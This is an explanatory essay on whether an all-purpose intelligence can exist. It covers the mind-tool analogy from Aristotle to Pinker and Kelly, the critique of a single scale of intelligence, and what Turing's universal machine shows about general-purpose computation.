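# Whether an all-purpose intelligence can exist: the comparison with tools and the critique of a single scale of intelligence

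## What do "general intelligence" and "one scale of intelligence" mean?

General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks in a wide range of environments. People are the standard example, since one person can cook, argue, read a map and learn chess. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how wide the range can be. Some hold that no intelligence is all-purpose, just as no tool is. A hammer, for example, works well on nails but poorly on screws.

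Another disagreement is about whether intelligence can be measured on one scale. People say that dogs are smarter than flies, that one pupil is brighter than the next, and that a machine may some day be cleverer than everyone. In speaking this way, they assume that intelligence is one quantity, of which each mind has more or less. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption, which they call the linear model of intelligence. On this model, all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, along a single line from less to more intelligent. The model doesn't specify how quickly anything moves along the line, but a forecast that machine intelligence will grow exponentially depends on the model, because exponential growth has to be growth in some quantity.

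### Two claims that can come apart

The sceptics claim that no intelligence is all-purpose and that intelligence is not one quantity. Either claim could be true and the other false, but the same person often makes both together. The psychologist Steven Pinker did so in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker concluded that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and in the next sentence that no omnipotent superintelligence will ever arrive.

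Minds could all be ranked on one scale of intelligence even if none of them had general intelligence. If every mind could only play chess, for example, they could be ranked by their skill at chess. Running speed is similar. It ranks all runners by a single number, but it isn't an all-purpose ability, since it doesn't help with swimming or long division.

Suppose two minds, A and B, can each learn any trade that people practise. They are equal except that A is better at learning languages, scoring 9 out of 10 to B's 6, and B is better at learning geometry, scoring 9 to A's 6. Both are very general. A judge who counts languages for 60 percent of the total will rate A more intelligent, by 7.8 to 7.2, and a judge who counts geometry for 60 percent will rate B more intelligent by the same margin. Unless something settles the weights, A and B cannot be ranked.

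The weights stop mattering only when one mind dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good at every task and better at some. A mind that dominated all the others would rank first under any weights, but the order of the minds below it could still depend on the weights, as it does for A and B.

Writers on the subject also treat the two ideas separately. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that some systems have broader intelligence than others, but deny that anyone can turn the difference into a single number without arbitrary choices. Pinker accepts a single number for comparing people, the score psychologists call *g*, but denies that an all-purpose intelligence exists.

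### Tasks, environments, and doing as against learning

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which condenses a century of psychologists' definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. The environment is everything the agent acts on and perceives. The agent also needs a goal and some way to find out what it is. A tester can explain the goal to a person but has to reward a rat with food. Legg and Hutter use rewards for machines too, since a machine may not understand language.

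A task consists of a goal and an environment, and changing either can make clever behaviour stupid. In Pinker's basketball example, a strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose on purpose, and a strategy that is smart under professional rules may be foolish under college rules. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Legg and Hutter's definition differs mainly in referring to multiple goals and a wide range of environments, and much of the dispute about generality depends on this difference.

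"General intelligence" could also require an agent to be able to do a task already, or only to be able to learn it. Legg and Hutter call most standard intelligence tests static because they consist of one-off problems, and so measure what a person knows and can solve now. In a dynamic test, the tester sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt, and watches how the person adapts. A gifted learner with little schooling might do badly on a static test but well on a dynamic one.

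Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and find that the answer depends on how much time the agent gets. If it must solve a problem at once, its success depends mostly on experience. If it has unlimited time, it could blindly try every possible solution, which takes hardly any intelligence. They settle on defining intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. Other researchers define it differently, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel count both success and adaptability as intelligence but doubt that anyone can weigh the two against each other.

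In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the same distinction to sort definitions of general intelligence in machines. One of the colleagues is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known critics of the idea of general intelligence. For each definition, they ask whether the machine must do the tasks or learn them, and which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. The answers combine to give "general" eight possible meanings, which concern only the range of tasks.

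### Four senses of "general"

Four senses are enough to follow the arguments. The universal and human-range senses are about how many tasks an agent can handle, while the statistical and mechanistic senses are about what, if anything, its successes have in common.

A *universal* intelligence does well in every computable environment, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate. Legg and Hutter devised a formula that scores an agent across all such environments. They wanted a measure that would apply to people, flies and chatbots, and thought a human-centred one far too limited. Pinker has this kind of intelligence in mind when he complains of a mystical power to solve any problem, and Goldfeder and colleagues criticize it as a goal that no machine with finite resources could reach.

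Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks that such attacks miss what most people mean by general intelligence. When LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS", Hassabis replied publicly that he was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and the entrepreneur Elon Musk accuse LeCun's side of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis holds that the human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. His claim covers as wide a range of tasks as universal intelligence but sets a lower standard, since the brain need only be able to learn each task eventually, under ideal conditions. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people meet neither standard.

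In the *human-range* sense, a general intelligence can do or learn roughly what people can. Most AI companies mean something like this. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people have a remarkable range but deny that it deserves the word "general". They admit that the dispute is partly about a word, but add that words matter a great deal when a field is choosing its end goal. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account, every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general to some degree, with no sharp line between the narrow and the general.

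The two remaining senses are easy to confuse, because both suggest that something single lies behind success at many tasks. Pinker separates them with the example of horsepower, a meaningful number that buyers can use to compare cars but that does not explain how a car moves. Explaining that requires describing the mechanism, including the pistons, fuel and crankshaft. In a second exchange, which Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker added the example of a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better suspension and sound system too, so one rating can sum up all three tolerably well, but an engineer could not learn from it how to build any of them.

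The *statistical* sense of general intelligence belongs with the ratings. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the number that summarizes this tendency. Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences between people but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Gary Lupyan disputes that the tests reveal any underlying attribute of the mind. A paper called *Defining Intelligence* applies the statistical sense to machines. It describes artificial general intelligence as a reflection of the variance shared by artificial systems' performances, meaning the part of their differences that is consistent across tests. Such a quantity describes a group, because with only one person or machine to test, there would be no differences between test-takers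 to correlate.

In the *mechanistic* sense, a general intelligence uses one procedure for many kinds of problem. Pinker denies that such a "wonder algorithm" exists and regards intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, each with its own abilities and limits. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," arguing that different kinds of problem need different kinds of cognitive ability. Howard Gardner, the psychologist who proposed the theory of multiple intelligences, also opposes an older picture of the mind as a set of flexible, all-purpose mechanisms.

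The followers of Charles Spearman, the psychologist who introduced *g*, take the other side. Legg and Hutter describe them as believing in a very general mental ability that contributes to all the others. This is close to the mechanistic sense but not quite the same, because something that influences every mental task could be either a single procedure or a feature that many separate procedures share, such as fast transmission along nerves.

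One can also aim for general ability without believing that it has a single source. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates this with engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer tunes the robot for its expected performance across the three sports. Another tries to build in "athletic intelligence", a hidden quantity that is supposed to produce skill at each sport. In the example, the first robot does well, but no finite amount of the hidden quantity can meet the conflicting demands of the three games. The paper stipulates this outcome, so the example illustrates the distinction but is not evidence about real robots. The paper also cautions that two systems can have the same mean score when one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest ones.

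### Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general intelligence, usually of at least human breadth and level. Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. The comparison is field by field, so the definition doesn't assume a single scale of intelligence.

The term AGI became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in an interview with Scientific American that researchers adopted it because they thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as playing chess, at which IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. They wanted to return to broadly capable, humanlike machines, and they used "AGI" to distinguish these from "narrow AI", which does a fixed set of tasks in one domain.

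More definitions have appeared since. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A Google DeepMind statement, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, which leaves out plumbing and folding laundry. An older test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. A system could meet DeepMind's standard and still fail this test. Another group at DeepMind grades systems from "emerging" to "superhuman", and in 2023 it rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI. Their scheme does not specify how many tasks, or which ones, a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow.

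Because the term allows so much latitude, informed people can look at the same machines and disagree about whether AGI exists. Four academics, including the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, have argued that it does by reasonable standards, though they grant that any exact threshold is arbitrary. Daily Nous summarizes their case in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that such claims confuse high test scores with flexibility in the real world, which he thinks the term has always meant.

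Denials of general intelligence vary in meaning as much as the definitions do. In his first exchange with Aaronson, Pinker called the concept meaningless. In the second, he allowed that one could define superintelligence and even recognize it on sight, as one could a perpetual motion machine, but he called it incoherent, meaning that it could not physically exist. Aaronson saw this as a large change of position. He considers a concept coherent if we would recognize the thing when we saw it, whether or not anyone could build it. Pinker replied that recognition on sight is a poor standard for science, and compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, an imagined bundle that matches no single phenomenon in the world. So "there is no such thing as general intelligence" can mean that the term has no definite meaning, that nothing of the kind could exist, or, as with LeCun and his co-authors,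 that specialized systems are better to build. A definition might answer the first objection, but it would not show that such a machine is possible or worth having.

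## How does the comparison between minds and tools argue against an all-purpose intelligence?

The comparison goes back at least to Aristotle, who thought that a good tool has one use but did not think the same of the mind. In *Politics*, written around 350 BC, he contrasts nature with the stingy smith who makes the Delphic knife to serve many uses. Nature, he says, makes each thing for a single use because a tool is best made when it serves one purpose. He wanted to show that nature had made women and slaves for different roles.

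Later in the same work, Aristotle applies the rule to jobs. He criticizes Carthage for letting one man hold several public offices, and says that a lawmaker should not make the same person a musician and a shoemaker. He makes an exception for small states, presumably because they have too few citizens to give each post to a different person. The rule is about how well a tool works, since a Delphic knife does cut and Aristotle objects only that a knife with one use would cut better.

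### Aristotle and Descartes on hands and minds

In *On the Parts of Animals*, Aristotle describes the human hand as an organ with no single use. He says that other animals have one means of defence each and can never put it down, as if they had to sleep with their sandals on. The hand is "talon, hoof, and horn, at will", and it can also be a spear or a sword, because it can grasp either. He therefore counts the hand as many organs and calls it "an instrument for further instruments".

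The earlier philosopher Anaxagoras held that people are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. Aristotle thinks people have hands because they are the most intelligent animals. He argues that it makes more sense to give a flute to someone who can already play than to teach whoever owns one to play, and that nature likewise gave hands to the animal that could use the most tools.

In *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), Aristotle extends the comparison to thought. Just as the hand is a tool of tools, he says, the mind is the "form of forms", able to take on the form of anything it thinks about. When someone thinks of a stone, the stone's form is in the soul, though the stone itself is not. Aristotle argues that because people can think about anything, the mind can have no nature of its own apart from this capacity, since a fixed nature would interfere with it. He also concludes that the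 mind has no bodily organ. Anyone who attributes general intelligence to a brain or a computer cannot accept that conclusion.

René Descartes objects to reasoning from hands to minds. At the start of *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished early work, he complains that people see one likeness between two things and then assume others. They notice that the same hands don't easily adapt to both farming and harp-playing, and infer that a person should also study only one science. He thinks the inference fails because manual skill depends on training the body, whereas the sciences consist entirely in the mind's knowing. He says human wisdom stays the same whatever it studies, just as sunlight stays the same whatever it shines on.

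In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes argued that a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each particular action. He thought that no one could in practice fit one machine with enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life. People can cope because reason is a "universal instrument" that they can use in any situation. A machine might therefore do some things better than people, as a clock keeps time better, but it would fail at others, and its failures would show that it acted without understanding.

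Descartes accepted that machines are specialized but made an exception for reason, which he did not think was a mechanism. Someone who believes that thinking is a physical process in the brain can't make that exception. They must either deny that human reason is a universal instrument or accept that a mechanism can be one.

### The modern versions

In a 2023 Harvard Gazette interview, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, Steven Pinker called artificial general intelligence "incoherent, like a 'general machine' is incoherent." Cranes and clocks are both machines, but an engineer asked to build a machine in general could not start without knowing what it had to do. For Pinker, real intelligence consists of algorithms that solve particular kinds of problems in particular kinds of worlds. He thinks we will probably always have devices that beat people at some challenges and lose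 to them at others.

Pinker gave his reasons in his 2022 essay, which claims that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He starts from David Hume's idea that no goal is intelligent or unintelligent in itself. A system cannot reason its way to its goals from nothing, so natural selection or an engineer has to build them in. No physical system can know in advance every law of the world it will act in, either. Pinker infers that each intelligence suits certain goals and surroundings, and he expects engineers to keep producing "better and better gadgets", such as the best possible translator or dishwasher-emptier. He writes that only someone who thought of intelligence as an all-powerful elixir would care whether the best automatic driver was also a good babysitter.

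In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website The Technium in 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues from an engineering maxim that he applies to everything made or born: "You cannot optimize every dimension." He grants that someone could build a mind like a Swiss army knife, which would do many things passably but none very well. He also draws a parallel with industrial machines. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

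Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that no single type of intelligence can do everything. The philosopher Magnus Vinding goes further than the others. In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), he says that cognitive abilities are themselves tools, and that it is "tools all the way down". In his account, RNA is a tool that built another tool, DNA, which built the many structures of the brain. He is willing to be called an eliminativist about intelligence, meaning he thinks the word doesn't refer to any special thing.

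### The argument in numbered steps

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but they share enough for a reconstruction:

1. A tool is good or bad only for a purpose.
2. Different purposes make conflicting demands on a tool.
3. So no tool is best for every purpose.
4. Minds are like tools in this respect.
5. So no mind is best for every purpose.

Pinker argues mostly for the premise that a tool is good only for a purpose, Kelly for the premise that purposes conflict, and Vinding for the premise that minds are like tools. Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions.

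Few people dispute that a tool is good only for a purpose, but that doesn't mean each purpose needs its own tool. In Pinker's basketball example, a coach who can predict which plays will win can also predict which will lose, and can use the same knowledge to win a game or to throw it. In a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker said that a system's goals are separate from its computational abilities. If so, the same abilities can serve different goals at different times.

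A single goal can also cover many tasks. Pinker's 2022 essay describes GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, as superb at the one thing its designers built it to do, extrapolate text. He added that nobody was using it to write legal briefs except to show off how well it could fake one. Eight months later, discussing the newer ChatGPT with the Harvard Gazette, he suggested that clients should perhaps not pay expensive lawyers to draft wills and divorce agreements that a program could generate. People write about law, cooking and physics, so a program that continues their text well has to learn something about each.

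### How far do purposes conflict?

A hammer needs a heavy, blunt head and a knife needs a thin edge, and one piece of steel cannot have both shapes. Minds have similar limits. A mind has finite memory, and it cannot use the time it spends on one problem to work on another. A habit of answering quickly helps in an emergency but causes mistakes in a proof. Because at least some purposes make conflicting demands on a mind, no mind with fixed resources is best at everything.

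But different goals also share subproblems. A cook, a surgeon and a general all have to estimate quantities, remember what they have already done, predict what will happen next and put steps in order. Anything that makes a mind better at planning helps with all three jobs, without a trade-off between them. Physical tools share less, because the shape that makes a hammer good at driving nails doesn't help it cut. How much a mind loses by being broad therefore depends on how much its tasks overlap, and neither Kelly's maxim nor Pinker's definition establishes how much they do.

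A stronger objection, from Deutsch, is that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require, so a specialist that cannot look outside its specialty will eventually fail at its own job. In 1900, someone who wanted abundant electricity for the year 2000 would not have guessed that an answer lay in the properties of the uranium atom. A machine built then to solve the problem, but unable to think about uranium, would never have invented nuclear power. He adds that winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and skill at crossword puzzles.

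Pinker grants that such a machine might need unlimited knowledge, but asks why it would need unlimited goals. Engineers could set it to find a new melody or a new cure without giving it any wish to get up and walk around. The distinction is fair, but Pinker concedes a lot by making it, since a system that could draw on any knowledge to find a cure would already be general in a sense that matters to most people in the dispute.

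However, Deutsch's examples are all major discoveries, and a lift controller can do its job without thinking about uranium. Deutsch replies that small advances always run into dead ends too, but he gives no example. The nuclear case also doesn't show that one mind has to hold all the knowledge, since many specialists developed nuclear power together. His objection does count against dividing knowledge among specialists who cannot consult one another.

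In the same conversation Pinker also made a weaker claim. He asked why anyone would want a machine that could both fly people across the Atlantic and perform brain surgery when specialization is so much more efficient, though he allowed that "maybe there's such a machine". He had made a similar point to Aaronson about the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s. He thinks nobody has built one because it would be very hard and of doubtful benefit, though it is physically possible.

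General-purpose devices are sometimes cheaper than specialized ones, so an argument from cost has to compare prices. Deutsch points out that manufacturers now use programmable chips in washing machines because the chips cost less than purpose-built circuits. Aristotle's exception for small states seems to have a similar practical basis, since a town with few citizens doesn't have enough people to appoint a separate official for every task.

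### Best at everything, or good at very many things?

Suppose there are ten tasks and ten specialists. Each specialist scores 10 on its own task and 0 on the others. An eleventh system scores 8 on all ten. Every step of the numbered argument is true here, since each task has a specialist that beats the eleventh system. Yet that system is good at all ten tasks, and it would be the wise choice for anyone who could have only one of the eleven and didn't know which task would come up.

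The numbered argument therefore rules out a mind that is best at everything, but allows one that is good at very many things. To rule out the second kind, a sceptic must add a premise about the size of the loss, for instance that a system covering all ten tasks could score no more than 2 on any of them. Kelly adds something like this when he says that a Swiss army knife of a mind would do nothing very well. He offers no measurement to support this claim about minds, though it may be true of pocketknives, whose blades and screwdrivers have to fold into one small handle. He says he sees no evidence of a mind that escapes the trade-off, but then admits that "we simply haven't invented enough varieties of minds to see the full space".

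Gopnik's argument has the same gap. Even if no single type of intelligence can do everything, one mind might have several types, just as one person can have both a good ear for music and a good sense of direction.

A superintelligence only has to outperform the best people, not the best possible specialized machines. If the best human experts scored 6 on each of the ten tasks, the system that scored 8 on all of them would be a superintelligence, even though a specialized machine beat it on every task.

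Aaronson gives some reason to think that people score well below the highest possible level. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a tight energy supply limited the size of the human brain, and evolution did not shape it for subjects, such as algebraic number theory, that had no survival value. These facts suggest that greater than human ability is possible, at least in some fields, but they don't show that a single machine could have it in all of them.

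The nearest thing to evidence for the extra premise is Kelly's point that, in two centuries of industry, no single machine has matched the range of an ordinary human body. But factory owners wanted looms and cranes and had little reason to pay for one machine that could do everything a labourer does, so its absence partly reflects what people chose to build. Kelly's example also concerns physical strength and dexterity, so it applies to thinking only if minds are like tools, which is the point in dispute.

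The comparison therefore succeeds as an argument against Pinker's "omnipotent" problem-solver, but it doesn't count against the more modest claims that many defenders of general intelligence make. Demis Hassabis, for example, could keep his claim that the brain can in principle learn anything computable and still agree that a specialist would learn some things faster.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

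In his first reply to Pinker, Aaronson tried to show that a machine could deserve the name "superintelligence" without anyone having to define intelligence. He imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. It could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, assuming that thinking is a kind of computation. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Einstein took about ten years to get from one to the other, which is under four days at a thousand times the speed. Aaronson then added equally fast copies of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker himself. He argued that together they would soon be the main intellectual force on earth.

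Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein did less well in quantum physics, and he proposed a world government as the remedy for the danger of war. If he had thought faster, he would have reached the same poor ideas sooner.

Pinker also argued that speed alone is of little use in science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of candidates, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster reaches theories only about ten units more complex, since ten doublings make 1,024. A scientist needs the ability to search the right small part of the space of theories, and must still wait for experiments, whose length depends on the processes being studied.

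Aaronson replied that he had already accounted for the search, because a simulated Einstein would have all of Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before the programmers sped him up. This answers Pinker's point about blind search but not the one about experiments. Aaronson had conceded in his original example that the machine would have to wait a painfully long time for experimental results.

The example doesn't refute the numbered argument, because none of the simulated people is the best at everything. But it shows how machines could surpass people at most intellectual work even if no single mind among them were all-purpose. Pinker could call this group a collection of specialists. However, an engineer could run all the simulations on one computer and have a program pass each question to the simulation best suited to it. Whether the result is one broad intelligence or many narrow ones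 depends largely on how we count them.

In a later exchange, Pinker said that it is hard enough to build a tool that does one thing well, such as driving, and that the difficulty multiplies with every task included under "everything". Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic making the same complaint about the general-purpose computer and asking why one device should play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. The sceptic would have been right that the work would take a very long time, but wrong that the device made no sense. The story is a good answer to the charge that an all-purpose intelligence is incoherent, but it isn't evidence that one will arrive, since people also imagined nuclear vacuum cleaners, which never became products.

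Aaronson also doubts that the word "tool" is as reassuring as it sounds. He says people can regard aeroplanes and smartphones as mere tools because people can still do so many things that the devices can't. A machine is a tool if somebody uses it, however much it can do.

### Minds as makers of tools

The remaining premise is that minds are like tools. Vinding supports it by treating every cognitive ability as a tool, but he uses the word for anything that can help achieve goals, including RNA, good looks, a sexy voice and a brain. In that broad sense, minds do consist of tools. But Kelly's argument works only if minds are like tools in a narrower sense, in that designing them for one use makes them worse at others, and Vinding's definition doesn't show this.

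Vinding's view is also about what a mind is made of, whereas the numbered argument is about what a mind can do. A hand's bones, tendons and nerves each have a specific job, yet the hand can hold a spear or a flute. Likewise, a mind made entirely of specialized parts might be able to learn a wide range of tasks.

Aristotle's account of the hand suggests a further reply to the sceptics, that the mind is more like a toolmaker than a tool. The hand is a worse weapon than a talon and a worse hammer than a hoof, but it can pick up tools that work better than either. Similarly, a hammer is specialized for nails and a screwdriver for screws, but a person who can make or choose tools can do both jobs well, and has a much wider range than any single tool.

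Vinding's own history of humanity fits this reply quite well. He rejected the claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions, objecting that a clever head without arms or legs could only regret lacking them. In his view, people prevailed because they combined upright walking, vocal cords, dexterous hands and a brain that could acquire culture. With these they built up a stock of further tools, which meant they mostly didn't have to go near lions. He is right that the brain could not have done this alone, but animals that could make and use new tools still prevailed over animals whose weapons were part of their bodies.

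One of the people Vinding was answering argued more generally that the whole point of cognitive ability is to make the most of whatever in one's surroundings can serve as a tool. Vinding replied that people differ in which tools they can make the most of. The best aids for a mathematical genius with poor social skills are probably not the best aids for a charming person who cannot do mathematics. So even toolmaking may be several abilities rather than one, and a mind could be strong in some and weak in others.

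The toolmaker reply also weakens Kelly's claim that a "do everything" mind must lose to specialized agents. A mind that can write a chess program can play chess as well as the program by consulting it. Pinker's own definition of intelligence, using information to attain a goal, covers building a program in order to win. A critic could object that the program is then playing the chess, and the critic is right if only unaided thought counts.

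Making tools takes time, though, and someone who starts making a spear when a lion is already charging won't finish it in time. Toolmaking also takes knowledge, and Pinker and Deutsch agree that much of this has to come from experiments, which a faster thinker cannot speed up beyond a certain point. So a toolmaker who can make a very wide range of tools could still lose to a specialist when the problem is urgent or the evidence is slow to collect.

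## Is the computer already an all-purpose tool?

The computer seems to be a counterexample to the claim that no tool is all-purpose. One laptop can play chess, keep accounts and edit films, and its owner can give it a new task by changing the program and leaving the hardware as it is. The British mathematician Alan Turing worked out how one machine could do this before anyone had built an electronic computer.

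### A machine that can imitate any other

Turing wanted to settle the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), the question of whether a fixed method can decide, for any mathematical statement, if it has a proof. To answer it, he needed an exact definition of a method. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he started from a person calculating on paper and reduced the work to the smallest possible steps.

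His imaginary machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules lists what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

One of Turing's example machines prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, using four states. In the first state it prints 0 and moves right. In the second it moves right without printing, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right without printing and returns to the first state. The second and fourth states leave blank squares, which more complicated machines need for rough notes.

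A machine like this is as specialized as a hammer, because printing a different sequence requires a different table. But a table of rules is a short text, so it can be written on a tape. Turing devised a code that turns any table into a whole number. The table for the alternating machine becomes a number with 47 digits.

Turing then described a universal machine, which starts with another machine's table of rules coded on its tape. It also uses the tape to record the other machine's state and the symbols on that machine's tape. At each step it looks up the rule that applies and updates the record, so it prints whatever the other machine would have printed. Its own table never changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that, in modern terms, the coded table is a program and the universal machine is a computer.

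In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing concluded that nobody needs endless different machines for different jobs. The office work of programming one machine replaces the engineering work of building many. Turing (1950) repeated the point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, writing that, "considerations of speed apart", one digital computer can do every computing job if it is suitably programmed for each.

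Descartes doubted that anyone could fit enough arrangements of parts into one machine, but a universal machine keeps the same parts and changes only the symbols on its tape. Turing's design also counts against Pinker's remark that a "general machine" is incoherent, at least for machines that process information. An engineer can start building a general computer at once because Turing specified that it must be able to follow any table of rules. The computer can control a crane but can't lift a load itself.

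The computer is consistent with the conclusion that no tool is best for every purpose, but it shows that purposes conflict less than the comparison with hammers and knives suggests. One piece of steel cannot have the shape of both a hammer and a knife, but a chess program and an accounting program can take turns in the same memory. The computer's designers also don't need to know in advance what people will use it for.

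Aristotle described the hand, roughly, as something that holds tools, and he thought this made it more versatile than a talon or a hoof. By the same reasoning, the computer would be versatile even if, as a sceptic could say, the real tools are the programs, each with its own job, and the computer merely holds them.

### What universality guarantees

A universal computer can carry out any computation that some Turing machine could, given the right program and enough time and memory. The Church–Turing thesis adds that this includes every procedure a person could carry out by following rules mechanically. The thesis is named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, who had published a very different-looking definition of computability shortly before Turing did. Turing outlined a proof that the two definitions cover exactly the same calculations, which is one reason to think they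 capture something real.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that people often misunderstand the thesis, particularly in the philosophy of mind. One mistake is to infer from it that the mind must be a computer. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, argues that the thesis does not support this view. It concerns what people can do by following rules, and leaves open whether everything a mind does is rule-following of that kind. Piccinini considers the claim that inner computations explain our mental abilities an empirical hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

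Even a universal computer cannot answer every well-defined question. Some of Turing's machines print digits for ever, while others get stuck and print only finitely many. Suppose one machine could determine from any machine's coded table whether that machine gets stuck. A new machine could then go through the list of those that never get stuck, printing the opposite of the first machine's first digit, then the opposite of the second machine's second digit, and so on. The new machine would never get stuck either, so it would be on the list, say in fiftieth place. But then its fiftieth digit would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible, so no machine can determine from every table whether the machine it describes gets stuck. From this Turing showed that the decision problem has no general solution. Special-purpose computers have the same limit, so it gives them no advantage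 over a universal one.

A universal computer still needs a program, and this limit matters more to the dispute about intelligence. A computer with an empty memory is universal, but it can't play chess or translate a letter. When Turing wrote in 1950, several digital computers were already working, but nobody had a program that could hold a conversation. He thought someone would have to write one, or write a simpler program that could learn as a child does.

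A computer can be an all-purpose tool without being intelligent. Computers show that one piece of hardware can run programs for an enormous range of tasks. To show that general intelligence is possible, one would also need a program, or a set of programs, that can handle a wide range of tasks without a person rewriting it for each.

### Kelly on time, memory and tissue

Kevin Kelly thinks the idea of universal computation has misled people into expecting general-purpose minds. In his essay on The Technium, he takes the Church–Turing thesis (which he misdates to 1950; it is from the 1930s) to mean that all computation is equivalent given infinite memory and time. He objects that no real computer has either. In practice, an answer may come too late to be useful, and two very different systems will not be equivalent "in real time".

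He is right that time matters. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out every step a chip does. But if the chip does a billion simple steps a second, a person doing one step a second would need almost 32 years to match one second of its work.

Turing knew this too. In a 1952 discussion, which Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to Turing's 1950 essay, the mathematician Max Newman said that a routine to make the Manchester computer analyse every possible game of chess would take an hour or two to write, but thousands of millions of years to run. Turing agreed that "this time factor" would involve all the real technical difficulty.

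Kelly's point about memory is weaker. A computation that finishes uses only a finite amount of tape, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of Turing's tape as finite but always extendable. A real computer therefore needs only enough memory for the job at hand, and its owner can often add more without redesigning the processor.

Kelly also claims that equivalent modes of thinking can only run on equivalent physical materials, and that very humanlike thought needs very humanlike "wet tissue". Building such tissue would be expensive, and he points out that people can already make a human in nine months.

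This doesn't follow from the point about time. Two computers with different chips can both play a film at normal speed if each shows every frame on time. Similarly, a silicon system could keep pace with human thought if it ran the relevant processes fast enough. Kelly needs a further premise, that silicon could never do this with a practical amount of resources, and he offers no measurements to support it. Turing observed that Charles Babbage designed his nineteenth-century Analytical Engine to be entirely mechanical, and concluded that electricity is not theoretically important to computing, though it helps with speed.

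ChatGPT, which runs on ordinary silicon chips, already produces humanlike text as fast as people can read it. Kelly could fairly answer that the process behind the text is unlike human thinking, and he expects machines on silicon to think in alien ways. Even if he is right, an alien mind could handle a very wide range of tasks. His claim about tissue is an argument that human thought is hard to copy efficiently, and it doesn't affect whether general intelligence is possible.

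### The price of generality in a chip

Engineers can measure how much energy a general-purpose machine wastes. In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2010) compared a program compressing high-definition video on a general-purpose system with four processors to a circuit designed only for that job. The general-purpose system used about 500 times as much energy.

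Most of the energy went on overheads. Compressing video involves vast numbers of simple calculations, such as finding the difference between two pixels in neighbouring frames. A general-purpose processor has to fetch an instruction, fetch the data and keep track of both before it can do each one. Each instruction used about 140 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the calculation itself needed less than one. Fetching instructions took less than a third of the total energy, so eliminating that step alone would not have helped much.

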